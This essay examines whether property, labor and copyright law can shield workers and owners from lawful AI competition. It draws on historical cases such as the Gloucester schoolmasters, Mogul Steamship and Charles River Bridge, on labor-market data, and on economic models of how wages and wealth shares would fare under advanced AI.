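# Can Property, Labor and Copyright Law Protect People from Lawful AI Competition?

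## Why is losing to a lawful competitor not a violation of rights?

In a market economy, people and firms may win customers, jobs and audiences from one another by making a better or cheaper offer. If they do so without fraud, force, theft or breach of contract, the competition is lawful, and courts do not normally treat the loser's loss as a wrong, however large. English judges applied this rule to schoolmasters six centuries ago. The rule matters more now because artificial intelligence (AI) competes for work in translation, programming, illustration and professional advice, and could come to compete for most of the work people do. People whose livelihoods are in danger usually look to property, labor and copyright law for protection. How much these laws protect them depends on what a right is and what counts as violating one.

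Suppose a freelance translator loses every client within a year to an AI translation service. The service copied none of the translator's work, and neither its owner nor the clients broke a contract. (Whether real services infringe copyright by training on human translations is a separate question.) Whom could the translator sue, and for what?

The translator's clients paid for the jobs they ordered and never promised to order more. The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell argues in *Competition Wrongs* (2020) that nobody has an enforceable right to sell their labor, and that people who decline to buy it wrong no one. Every available claim against the AI company requires a fact that is missing here. Copyright infringement requires copying, false advertising requires a misleading statement, and interference with business relations requires more than a lower price. The government never guaranteed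 the translator clients either, so the translator has no one to sue, despite losing perhaps a whole career.

### The argument in premises

The translator's position can be turned into an argument about people in general:

1. A right gives its holder a remedy only against someone who violates it.
2. Lawful competition violates nobody's rights.
3. AI systems could out-compete people in most roles, in production and in decision-making, by lawful competition alone.
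4. So everyone could respect every right in full while people lose most of their economic and political influence.

Economic influence here means the power to affect what an economy produces and for whom, through work, spending or ownership. Political influence means the power to affect what governments do, through votes, money, argument, organisation or refusal to cooperate.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The premise that AI could out-compete people in most roles is a forecast, which depends on how far AI is already displacing people and how general its abilities become. The premise that lawful competition violates no right is a claim about law. It is most likely to fail in labor law, which puts duties on employers who cut jobs, and in copyright law, where some now argue that AI works can harm an author by flooding the market. The premise that rights work only against violators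 might be true and still matter little if shared ownership, taxes or market rules can protect people where there is no wrongdoer, or if legislatures create new rights for that purpose.

The argument also works only if people's influence comes from their roles, a premise missing from the list. Someone who lives on dividends keeps economic influence without a job, and a citizen without a job keeps a vote. The conclusion therefore depends on what property owners retain, and on whether people who lose economic value also lose political influence, as researchers who write about "gradual disempowerment" expect. The history of earlier groups who lost their place to lawful competitors is evidence on both points.

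Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes the stronger claim that AI development starts out lawful and then produces autonomous systems that courts cannot classify as either legal or illegal. The argument above does not depend on that claim, because a court could easily classify the translator's case and would dismiss it. Veitch comes closer to the translator's problem when describing investment in AI as a bet that the value of human labor will fall, and it is legal to make and win that bet.

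### Claims, liberties and losses without a wrong

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "right", which lawyers use for several different things. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated them. A claim-right puts a duty on someone else. If a landowner has a claim-right that a neighbor stay off the land, the neighbor has a duty to stay off, and the landowner can enforce it. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", means only that the person who holds it has no duty to refrain from the act. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a guest to eat it if he can, but do not agree to keep out of his way. The guest does nothing wrong by eating the salad, and an owner does nothing wrong by holding on to the dish so tightly that the guest can't.

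In trade, people mostly have liberties to compete, so a translator and an AI company may both offer translations, and neither has a duty to let the other succeed. Singer (1983), in *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld*, gives the example of a shoe seller, whose liberty to sell shoes puts no duty on anyone else not to open a shoe shop across the road. People who invoke "the right to earn a living" are usually describing a liberty but want it to work as a claim, which would put a duty on others. Hohfeld found eminent judges making the same mistake when they called a trader's liberty to deal with willing customers a right, and then inferred that everyone else must have a duty not to interfere.

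Hohfeld wrote that whether a particular liberty should come with a claim against interference is a question of justice and policy. The premise that competition violates no right therefore describes what courts and legislatures have decided, and they could have decided otherwise.

Lawyers also distinguish between harm and wrong. A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong gives the victim standing to complain and to demand an apology or compensation from a particular person. One often occurs without the other, and lawyers call harm without wrong *damnum sine injuria* or *damnum absque injuria* (damage without legal injury). The standard example is competition harm, a loss that someone suffers because others prefer a rival.

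The law allows people to do each other a great deal of damage. By Singer's account, the classical English theorists of law, Jeremy Bentham, John Austin and John Stuart Mill, played this down. They pictured citizens as free to do as they liked so long as they hurt nobody, which does not describe a market. Efficient firms drive others out of business, employers replace workers with machinery, and companies move away and take jobs with them. From about 1880, legal writers began to treat such losses as a central feature of the legal system. In 1894 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the blunt example that a man may open a shop in a village that can support only one, expecting and intending to ruin the deserving widow who already runs one there.

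### The schoolmasters and the steamship company

The maxim goes back at least to a 1410 dispute over school fees, recorded in Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval English law reports. Two masters of the grammar school at Gloucester sued a third man who had opened a school in the town. The prior of Lanthony, who by ancient custom appointed Gloucester's schoolmasters, had appointed the plaintiffs. They used to charge 40 pence or two shillings (24 pence) a quarter for each child, but after the new school opened they could get only 12 pence, a fall of 50 to 70 percent.

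The schoolmasters' lawyer argued that the owner of an old market could sue someone who set up a new one that harmed it, so the master of an old school should be able to sue too. The judges thought that the schoolmasters, unlike the market owner, had no "estate" in their post, meaning no lasting property interest. Justice Hill called the post a ministry for the time being. He added that when another man, equally learned, came to teach the children, this was a virtuous and charitable thing and a relief to the people. Justice Hankford compared the schoolmasters to a miller who loses customers because his neighbor builds a second mill. The miller cannot sue over the lost customers, but he can sue if the neighbor stops the water from reaching his mill. Hankford said that damage can exist without injury, meaning that a person can suffer a loss without a legal wrong. The schoolmasters lost and had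 to pay a penalty for bringing the suit.

The decision was partly about jurisdiction. Chief Justice Thirning also held that teaching children was a spiritual matter and that a common-law court could not try the prior's title. The market analogy failed on its facts, but no one challenged its principle. Medieval law did give some people an enforceable claim against new rivals, though not the schoolmasters.

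Nearly five hundred years later, *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* tested the rule against much rougher conduct. A group of shipowners in the trade between China and England formed a "conference", an association that fixed freight rates, in April 1884. According to The Spectator, the Mogul company joined at the start and the others shut it out the following year. The members wanted the homeward tea trade for themselves. They gave a 5 percent rebate to merchants who shipped only with them, and threatened to drop agents who worked for Mogul. When Mogul sent ships to load tea, they sent more ships to the same port and undercut its prices. Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost in every court, finally in the House of Lords on 18 December 1891. (Lawyers date the case to 1892, after the volume that reports it.)

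The Court of Appeal gave the fullest statement of the rule in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889). Lord Justice Bowen said a trader may not commit fraud or misrepresentation against a rival, intimidate, obstruct or molest them, or deliberately violate their rights, contractual or other. He found that the conference had done none of these things and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition" in the interest of its own trade. Lord Esher dissented. He thought the members had acted wrongfully by cutting freight rates far below anything that trade could justify, purely to stop Mogul from trading. Lord Justice Fry replied that drawing a line between fair and unfair competition "passes the power of the courts". In the House of Lords, Lord Bramwell asked what could be unfair that was neither forcible nor fraudulent. He also noted that Mogul had once taken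 part in the practices it was complaining about and wished to do so again.

*Mogul* is strong authority for the premise that lawful competition violates no right, since the judges protected conduct much nastier than offering a better service. But the boundary of lawful competition can change. Parliament later drew the line that Fry thought courts could not draw, and a cartel like the tea conference would now break the Competition Act 1998. That change came from legislation about markets, not from a finding that Mogul had owned its customers.

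### Why defend such a rule?

The moral defence starts from the idea that each person has their own life to run. Cornell quotes two philosophers who hold it. Ronald Dworkin, in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), compares people to swimmers in separate lanes. When one swimmer wins a prize, job or house, the others miss out, but each may concentrate on swimming because the winner never crossed into anyone else's lane. Dworkin argues that if causing this kind of loss were forbidden, no one could lead a life, since nearly everything worth having is something somebody else wanted. Deliberate harm is different because it takes away a decision that belonged to the victim, such as what happens to their body or property.

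In a 2006 article, Arthur Ripstein gives everyday examples of people losing out because of what others do. Someone who builds a better mousetrap takes customers from the old maker, an owner who closes a hotel hurts the restaurant next door, and a passenger who arrives early may take the last seat on the bus. Ripstein says that however badly this affects the loser, the winner has not become the loser's master, provided that the contests are really fair and people entered them voluntarily.

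Both accounts assume that the loser has alternatives. A swimmer who comes last still has a lane, and can enter another race or take up another sport. Similarly, a translator may be able to retrain as a court interpreter or an editor. If AI systems were better and cheaper at those jobs too, and at most others, the translator would still control a lane in Dworkin's sense, since nobody would have touched the translator's body or belongings, but would have little prospect of earning a living. Ripstein's condition of voluntariness is also harder to meet when people must compete in order to eat. None of this makes the AI company a wrongdoer. The moral defence establishes that the winner does not have to answer for the loss, but the swimming analogy can't settle whether the community should do something about it.

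Economists defend the rule on the ground that sales lost to a rival don't make society as a whole poorer. They call such a loss a pecuniary externality, a loss or gain that reaches other people only through changed prices. The judge and economist Richard Posner, whom Cornell also quotes, gives the example of two gas stations. If a new station draws drivers away from an old one, one owner's loss is the other's gain, and total wealth doesn't shrink. Blowing up the old station's pumps would reduce total wealth, so on this view the law should forbid that but allow the competition.

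This defence makes two claims, and the more attractive one, that competition makes society richer, depends on the displaced worker finding other work. Suppose a translator earned $60,000 a year, and the same clients now pay an AI service $1,000, which just covers its running costs. The clients save $59,000. If the translator finds other work at $40,000, they are $20,000 worse off, but the group as a whole is $39,000 better off, because the world still gets its translations and now gets the other work as well. If the translator finds no other work, they lose the full $60,000 and the group is $1,000 poorer, leaving aside the value of the translator's free time. The translator could instead keep the clients by charging $999, but would then earn only that. The other claim, that competition merely moves wealth, more or less holds whether or not the translator finds other work.

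Posner's argument treats a transfer of wealth as no loss to society, whoever ends up with the money. It therefore also fails to answer the worry that AI will shift spending power from people who work to people who own AI systems. Economic influence would shift with it, even in a year when total wealth rises. Some economists doubt even that the transfers are harmless in the aggregate, and have built a model in which firms that automate to beat each other all end up with fewer customers.

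### Wrongs that need no right

Cornell is the main dissenter from the philosophers' account, but disagrees with only part of it. Cornell agrees that offering a better or cheaper product wrongs nobody, and considers this an important insight. But Cornell rejects the lesson that Dworkin and Ripstein draw from it, that every wrong requires a violated right.

Coca-Cola sold a juice blend labeled "pomegranate blueberry" in capitals, though it was 99.4 percent apple and grape juice, with 0.3 percent pomegranate and 0.2 percent blueberry. POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice maker, sued, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. Coca-Cola had said nothing about POM. POM did not own its customers, and could not have objected if Coca-Cola had won them with real pomegranates. Still, Cornell argues, POM had a grievance of its own, separate from that of the misled shoppers, and the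 law reflects this by basing damages on POM's losses. A limousine company made a similar claim against Uber, alleging that Uber kept its costs down by unlawfully treating drivers as contractors. Labor rules exist to protect the drivers, but in 2019 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the company's claim.

Cornell considers several rights that might explain these grievances and finds each either too strong or too weak. A property-like right to one's customers is too strong, since POM could then sue honest competitors as well. A general right that everyone in the market obey the rules is too weak, because a fast-food chain would hold it just as much as POM does, and it would not explain why POM in particular has been wronged. Cornell proposes instead that a competition wrong combines a personal loss with conduct that undermines the public value of the competition. This proposal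 rests on a different explanation of why competitors usually owe each other nothing. Boxers may ignore each other's welfare because the match would be pointless otherwise, but only within limits set by gloves, foul rules and a ringside doctor. Similarly, people in business may harm their rivals because competition benefits the public, but they lose that permission when they deceive or exclude.

For people who lose work to AI, this means that a competitor's breach of a public rule can give them a complaint of their own. If the AI service falsely advertised that human linguists checked its work, the translator could complain, even though she never had a right to the clients. The same might hold if the service were cheap only because its owner broke safety or labor rules written to protect somebody else. Any new rule on how AI companies must behave could therefore also give the people they compete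 with grounds for complaint. But courts often deny rivals standing when the connection between the violation and the harm is indirect, as the US Supreme Court did in 2006 when a steel supplier alleged that its competitor had cheated on taxes. The orthodox view among American judges is also that competition law protects competition, not competitors, which would make POM only a convenient enforcer of the shoppers' interests. An honest and cheaper AI service breaks no public norm on either view, so the dispute makes no difference to a translator who loses work to one.

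On a bolder reading of Cornell, if the licence to harm rivals depends on competition being good for the public, competitors might lose that licence when competition leaves most people without a role. Cornell doesn't discuss AI, and the theory gives this reading only limited support. Under the theory, competitors need not weigh the social value of each choice, and the wrongs Cornell identifies lie in particular acts, such as a misleading label or an exclusive deal. It would take a further argument to show that the cumulative result of millions of honest sales is also a wrong.

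Even when a rival has broken a rule, someone must decide how much of the loss the breach caused. Lemley and McKenna (2020), in *Unfair Disruption*, find that courts have no settled way to do this when a new technology upends a market. The US Supreme Court let Sony sell video recorders in 1984 because people could use them lawfully, but in 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for promoting its software as a tool for infringement. (Lemley was one of Grokster's lawyers.) Lemley and McKenna argue that established firms often use copyright, patents or vague doctrines such as "unfair competition" against a rival when their real objection is to the new competition, and that courts accept these claims too readily. They add that these firms' forecasts of ruin for music, film or invention have almost always been wrong. That is a fair point about whole industries, but it offers little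 comfort to the people in them, and Lemley and McKenna concede that the old firms rarely share in the gains.

Lemley and McKenna propose a test borrowed from antitrust law. A court should count the disruption of a market as evidence in an intellectual property case only if the infringement itself caused it, and not if a rival that infringed nothing would have caused the same loss. They admit that the test will be hard to apply. It would also be severe for the translator. If the AI service turned out to have copied some of the translator's work without permission, the translator might recover something for the copying, but the lost clients would count only if a service built without that copying would have failed to win them.

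## How far is AI displacing people, and could it displace most of them?

People who worry about AI and work often treat three claims as one: that some workers are losing out now, that AI could make most human work uncompetitive, and that people would then lose influence as a group. Payroll and hiring records can test whether some workers are losing out now, but they are poor evidence on whether AI could take over most work. Judging that takes some economic theory and a view of how the technology will develop. Whether people would lose influence depends on ownership and votes as well as jobs.

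### Jobs that never open

The US labor market has not collapsed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment was only 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

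Young people starting office careers are doing worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied firms that use the payroll company ADP, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent.

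This gap arose because firms hired less, not because young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs at a higher rate than before. The decline appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Controlling for interest rates or remote work barely changes it, but controlling for education does. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations lost 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves this to 9 points. Either the market for young graduates weakened for some other reason, or AI is affecting graduates because they do the kind of work it does well. Some of the gap also opened before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it kept widening long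 after interest rates had peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt only beginners. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the 19 percent figure is not an estimate of AI's effect.

According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite tentative evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI, but their own data do not show higher rates for young workers.

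A larger but rougher estimate covers US white-collar workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Again, most of the missing workers were never hired. Nobody knows whether the old growth would have continued without AI, and the researchers cite higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Demand may be recovering. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000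 in professional and business services, although the overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent.

To the extent that AI is responsible, much of the loss is therefore hiring that never happens, which is especially hard to challenge in court. Someone who was never hired has no dismissal to contest and usually cannot find out that AI did the work instead. Layoff statistics also miss these people.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

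Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 through November, 21 percent of the total and up from 54,694 a year earlier. But the total fell by 41 percent, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The cuts attributed to AI average about 13,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people a month, around 1 percent of all workers.

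The count is also weak evidence about causes. It covers announced cuts, and CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, warns that it does not separate near-term cuts from later ones. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent, for example, runs to 2030. Employers also have reasons to misstate AI's role. Investors may prefer to hear about automation than about weak sales or past over-hiring, while a company worried about its reputation might not mention AI. New York has required employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs since 2025, but Giella writes that no notice cited it in the following year. Either AI caused none of those layoffs or some employers did not report it, so the true number could be well above or well below Challenger's.

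### Workers' share of income

If AI were moving income from workers to owners, the labor share, which is the part of national income paid for work, should fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. It fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By a different measure, workers' combined income has dropped below half of gross domestic product (GDP) for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

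AI can't explain most of the decline in the labor share, which has been falling for decades. The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory work abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently. Pay can also rise while the labor share falls. Real hourly compensation rose 1.3 percent over the four quarters of 2025, even though the labor share ended the year at what was then a record low.

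### From some jobs to most jobs

These statistics describe the effects of a technology that is still improving and spreading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies estimating that close to half of US workers use AI. In a 2025 test on economically valuable tasks, AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time. By November 2026, insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology firms in citing AI when they cut jobs.

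People who doubt that machines could displace most people usually point out that new work has always appeared. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey forecast, projects that the US economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

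New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. Past machines could each do only a narrow range of tasks. A power loom took over weaving, but it could not do the clerical jobs that opened up in the mill's office. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work people do, could take the new jobs as well as the old ones.

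Economists have a second reply, comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, if each does the work in which it gives up least. Suppose an hour of computing can translate 10 pages or complete 20 tax returns, while a person can translate 1 page or complete 1 return in an hour. The computer is better at both jobs, but it gives up two tax returns for each page it translates, while the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to translate and for the computer to do more tax returns.

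An hour of the person's translation saves a tenth of an hour of computing. If computing rents for $100 an hour, clients will pay the person at most $10 an hour, because above that the computer is cheaper. If the rent falls to $10, that maximum falls to $1. The person still has a comparative advantage and can find work, unless supervising them costs more than the computing they save.

Whether someone can live on $1 an hour depends on prices. If computers produce everything and all prices fall tenfold along with the wage, an hour's work still buys one translated page or two tax returns, as before. But cheaper computing does not necessarily make land cheaper. A room at $600 a month took 60 hours of work at $10 an hour and takes 600 at $1, out of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but it does not keep the wage above any particular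 level.

### Restrepo's economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, people and computing can substitute for each other in every kind of work:

work done = hours of human labor + (computing used ÷ α)

α is the computing needed to replace one hour of human labor at that task (a tenth of an hour for translation, in the example above). Restrepo's two main assumptions are that α eventually becomes finite for all valuable work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The model also has competitive markets, a fixed supply of human labor, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling labor and computing together doubles output.

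Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "accessory" work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Accessory work, perhaps including crafts, fine dining and live performance, can stay at the same scale without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. Computing eventually enters all bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the shortage would make it worth using computing for that task. People can still work alongside the computers or do accessory jobs.

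This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which many people take to imply that humans and AI would each specialise. Restrepo replies that only one side has to specialise in the standard trade example. A very large country trading with a tiny one, like AI trading with humanity, makes both goods and sets the prices.

In the long run, workers earn the value of the computing their work saves, or less if the work is accessory. Wages stop growing while output keeps rising with computing, so labor's share of income approaches zero. If all human work is equivalent to 10 units of computing and computers supply another 90, workers receive at most 10 percent of income. If computers supply 9,990 units, that maximum drops to 0.1 percent, even though no one's pay has fallen.

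Restrepo proves that total wages in the model end up higher than they were before AGI, so the outlook for living standards is better than the $1 translator might suggest. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least as much, as a group, outside it. Some individuals could still lose, and the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, automation arrives gradually. If computing power is plentiful but the know-how is missing, some wages drop suddenly, while people in the last jobs to be automated earn a large premium until those jobs are automated too.

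Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if AI and people need the same finite resource. Workers in an AGI-free zone would need farmland, energy and somewhere to live, and they could not go back to the old economy if data centers had outbid them for these. I expect land and energy to be scarce for at least some of the transition, so the guarantee about total wages seems to me the model's shakiest result.

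The assumption that computing can replace all human work is also questionable. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a missing "human touch", since few parents would deny a sick child a far better AI doctor. That is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but much less so where the human is part of what people are buying. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet audiences still follow human champions. Voters may likewise insist on human judges, and some parents on human teachers. No amount of computing turns a machine into a person, so α would be infinite for such work. If people also spent a steady share of their growing incomes on it, wages there would rise with the economy and the labor share would not go to zero. But nobody knows what share people would spend this way, and such jobs might support far fewer workers than today's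 economy does.

### Workers and horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers with that of farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then replaced. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and only about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, and in principle they kept a comparative advantage in something, but owners stopped breeding them once their work was worth less than their feed and stabling. Their decline is a good counterexample to the idea that usefulness, or a long history of finding new uses, guarantees a living.

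The comparison with horses doesn't predict what will happen to people, because people can own land, shares and computers, and can vote to tax those who do. Horses had no say in what happened to them and owned nothing, so every gain from the tractor went to somebody else. In Restrepo's model, a person who owns computing gets richer as labor's share of income collapses. Someone who has only their labor to sell may be no poorer than today, but accounts for a vanishing share of the spending that determines what the economy produces.

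## Does owning property protect people whose work has lost its value?

Someone with enough land or shares can live without a wage, and property law gives owners strong claim-rights. They can recover stolen goods, remove trespassers and demand compensation if the government takes their land. But these rights don't protect the market value of what they own. If lawful competition makes a factory or a licence worthless, the owner keeps it but has no claim under property law for the loss.

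### The bridge that lost its traffic

In 1785 the Massachusetts legislature chartered a company to build a toll bridge over the Charles River between Charlestown and Boston, where Harvard College ran a ferry. The company paid for the bridge, gave Harvard £200 a year to compensate for the ferry, and could collect tolls for 40 years, after which the state would own the bridge. It opened in June 1786, and in 1792 the legislature extended the term to 70 years. In 1828 the legislature chartered another company to build the Warren Bridge, which started about 260 feet from the old one on the Charlestown side. The new bridge had to become free once its builders recovered their costs, or after six years at most. It cut the old bridge's profits by half to two-thirds while it charged tolls, and left the old company with almost nothing once people could cross for free.

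The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. The old company argued that its charter was a contract, and that the legislature had implicitly promised not to allow a free bridge next to the company's own. In *Proprietors of the Charles River Bridge v. Proprietors of the Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Roger Taney rejected this argument. He held that a public grant gives a company only what its words clearly state, and this charter gave the company a bridge and its tolls, with no promise about other bridges. The new bridge had destroyed the company's income, but Taney wrote that all its rights therefore "remain unimpaired". Railroads had already ruined many turnpike companies, and he worried that if every charter came with an implied monopoly, the turnpikes would be "awakening from their sleep" to demand that courts shut the railroads down.

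Justice Joseph Story dissented. He thought no sensible investor would have accepted the charter if the legislature had openly reserved the power to build a free bridge alongside. In his view, the state could build a new bridge whenever the public needed one, provided that it compensated the old company. He compared the company to a mill owner whose stream the legislature diverts, so he treated its lost traffic like the lost water that Justice Hankford's miller could sue over. Taney treated the traffic like lost customers, for which the miller could not sue.

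Justice John McLean also thought that the state had wronged the company by diverting its bridge's traffic. In his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*, he asked whether a legislature that could not behead a citizen could "bleed him to death" instead. He argued that a bridge gets its value from the people who cross it, not from its timber and stone. Destroying the bridge would have done less damage than diverting its traffic, because the company could have rebuilt it.

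McLean was right about the economics, but Taney's rule became the law. Under that rule, governments can still promise protection from competition if they do so expressly. According to an editor's note in the same report, a charter that forbids any other bridge within two miles binds the state. But even an express monopoly may be narrow, since another court held that an exclusive right to run a toll bridge did not rule out a ferry. People who lose work to AI have a weaker case than the bridge company, because no government granted them a charter.

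### Taxi licences and Uber

Nearly two centuries later, Chicago's taxi owners made a similar argument about Uber. Chicago requires a licence, called a medallion, for each taxi and sets taxi fares. It did not regulate Uber until 2014, when it passed an ordinance that let Uber set its own fares. Taxi and livery companies sued, along with their lenders and insurers. They claimed that the city had taken their property without compensation and denied them equal treatment.

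A federal appeals court rejected all their claims in an opinion by Richard Posner, who also gave the example of the two gas stations. Posner (2016) wrote in *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago* that property "does not include a right to be free from competition". A licence to run a coffee shop does not let its owner stop a tea shop from opening, and a patent holder cannot stop someone from inventing a different product that does the same job. The medallion owners had never been able to exclude buses, bicycles or even new taxis, since the city could issue more medallions. A claim for compensation would have had merit if Chicago had confiscated the medallions, but the city had only exposed their owners to a new competitor.

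Posner answered the claim of unequal treatment by pointing out that many cities license dogs but not cats, because the animals differ. He said taxis and Uber differed too, because someone who hails a taxi on the street knows nothing about the driver, while Uber's customers agree to terms in advance and see the driver's name and ratings. His larger concern, like Taney's, was progress. He argued that if old businesses had a constitutional right to keep new ones out, people might still be using slide rules instead of computers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the owners' appeal in April 2017, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that took part in the case.

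Posner added that a legislature may later change or abolish an entitlement it created. Inverse Condemnation, a blog about property law, objects that courts protect people who rely on welfare benefits or public jobs, and that nobody can explain why reliance on a licensing system deserves less protection. The objection is fair, because the city's own rules had made the medallions valuable. But accepting it would help only people who hold something the government granted them.

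The rule in these cases applies to every source of income. If an AI service puts a translation agency out of business, the agency's shareholders have no more claim against the service than the translators do. Investors in the AI service would likewise have no claim if a better model took its customers. Owning assets therefore protects people only if those assets keep their value as the economy changes.

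### What people own today

Most people do not own enough to live on. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on wealth after full automation by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for the United States. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution but 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 percent held no stocks, even indirectly through a fund, and the Gini coefficient for publicly traded stocks appears to be well over 0.9.

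Most people's most valuable asset is their ability to work. A translator who earns $60,000 a year and will retire in 25 years expects to earn $1.5 million before then. The translator can't sell those years of work in advance, and an AI service can destroy the market value of that work without touching anything the translator owns. To replace the salary with investment income, the translator would need $1.5 million invested at a 4 percent annual return.

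If AI made capital much more productive, a smaller sum might be enough. At a return of 20 percent, $300,000 would yield $60,000 a year. But not every asset would benefit. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much from automation, since it produces neither computers nor energy. They expect the largest gains to go to owners of companies, especially new ones built around AI. Many of these are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

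Trammell and Patel argue that wages used to limit this kind of inequality. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who could use them earned more. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, because each new robot would stay useful however many there already were. Owners would eventually receive almost all income, as in Restrepo's model. Income would then be divided as wealth is, and would become more unequal if the rich saved more or earned higher returns than everyone else.

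### How a share shrinks while wealth grows

Owners who never lose a dollar can still lose most of their economic influence, because influence depends partly on how much other owners have. Suppose people start with 95 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 5 percent a year after they have paid for what they consume. Other owners start with the remaining 5 percent and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows 20 percent a year. With continuous compounding and a starting total of 100, the two groups' wealth changes as follows.

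| Year | People's wealth | Others' wealth | People's share | Land people could buy, compared with year 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 157 | 37 | 81% | 85% |
| 20 | 258 | 273 | 49% | 51% |
| 30 | 426 | 2,017 | 17% | 18% |

After 20 years, people are 2.7 times as rich and can buy 2.7 times as much of anything whose price has not changed. But they own less than half of total wealth, and after 30 years they own only about a sixth.

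The last column is based on the assumption that the price of land rises at the same rate as total wealth. In year 0, a family with $500,000 could buy two building plots if each cost $250,000. By year 20 the family has $1.36 million, but a plot costs $1.33 million, so the family can buy only one. By year 30 it has $2.24 million and can't afford half a plot.

The result depends much more on the gap between the growth rates than on the rates themselves. If *g* is the gap, people's share after *t* years is

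95 / (95 + 5*e*^(*gt*))

Their share falls to half in about 20 years if the gap is 15 percentage points, 59 years if it is 5 points, and 294 years if it is 1 point. If everyone's wealth grew equally fast, the shares would never change. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander examines the prediction that equally good AI advisers will give all investors the same return, making today's inequality permanent.

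Equal returns would not preserve people's share of wealth if they spent more. The gap in the example would be the same if everybody earned 20 percent but people spent 15 percent of their wealth each year. Rich people could avoid this by spending only 1 percent a year, in which case they would still own about 94 percent of the total after 20 years. But a translator with $300,000 who needs $60,000 a year would have to spend the entire return, so their wealth would not grow.

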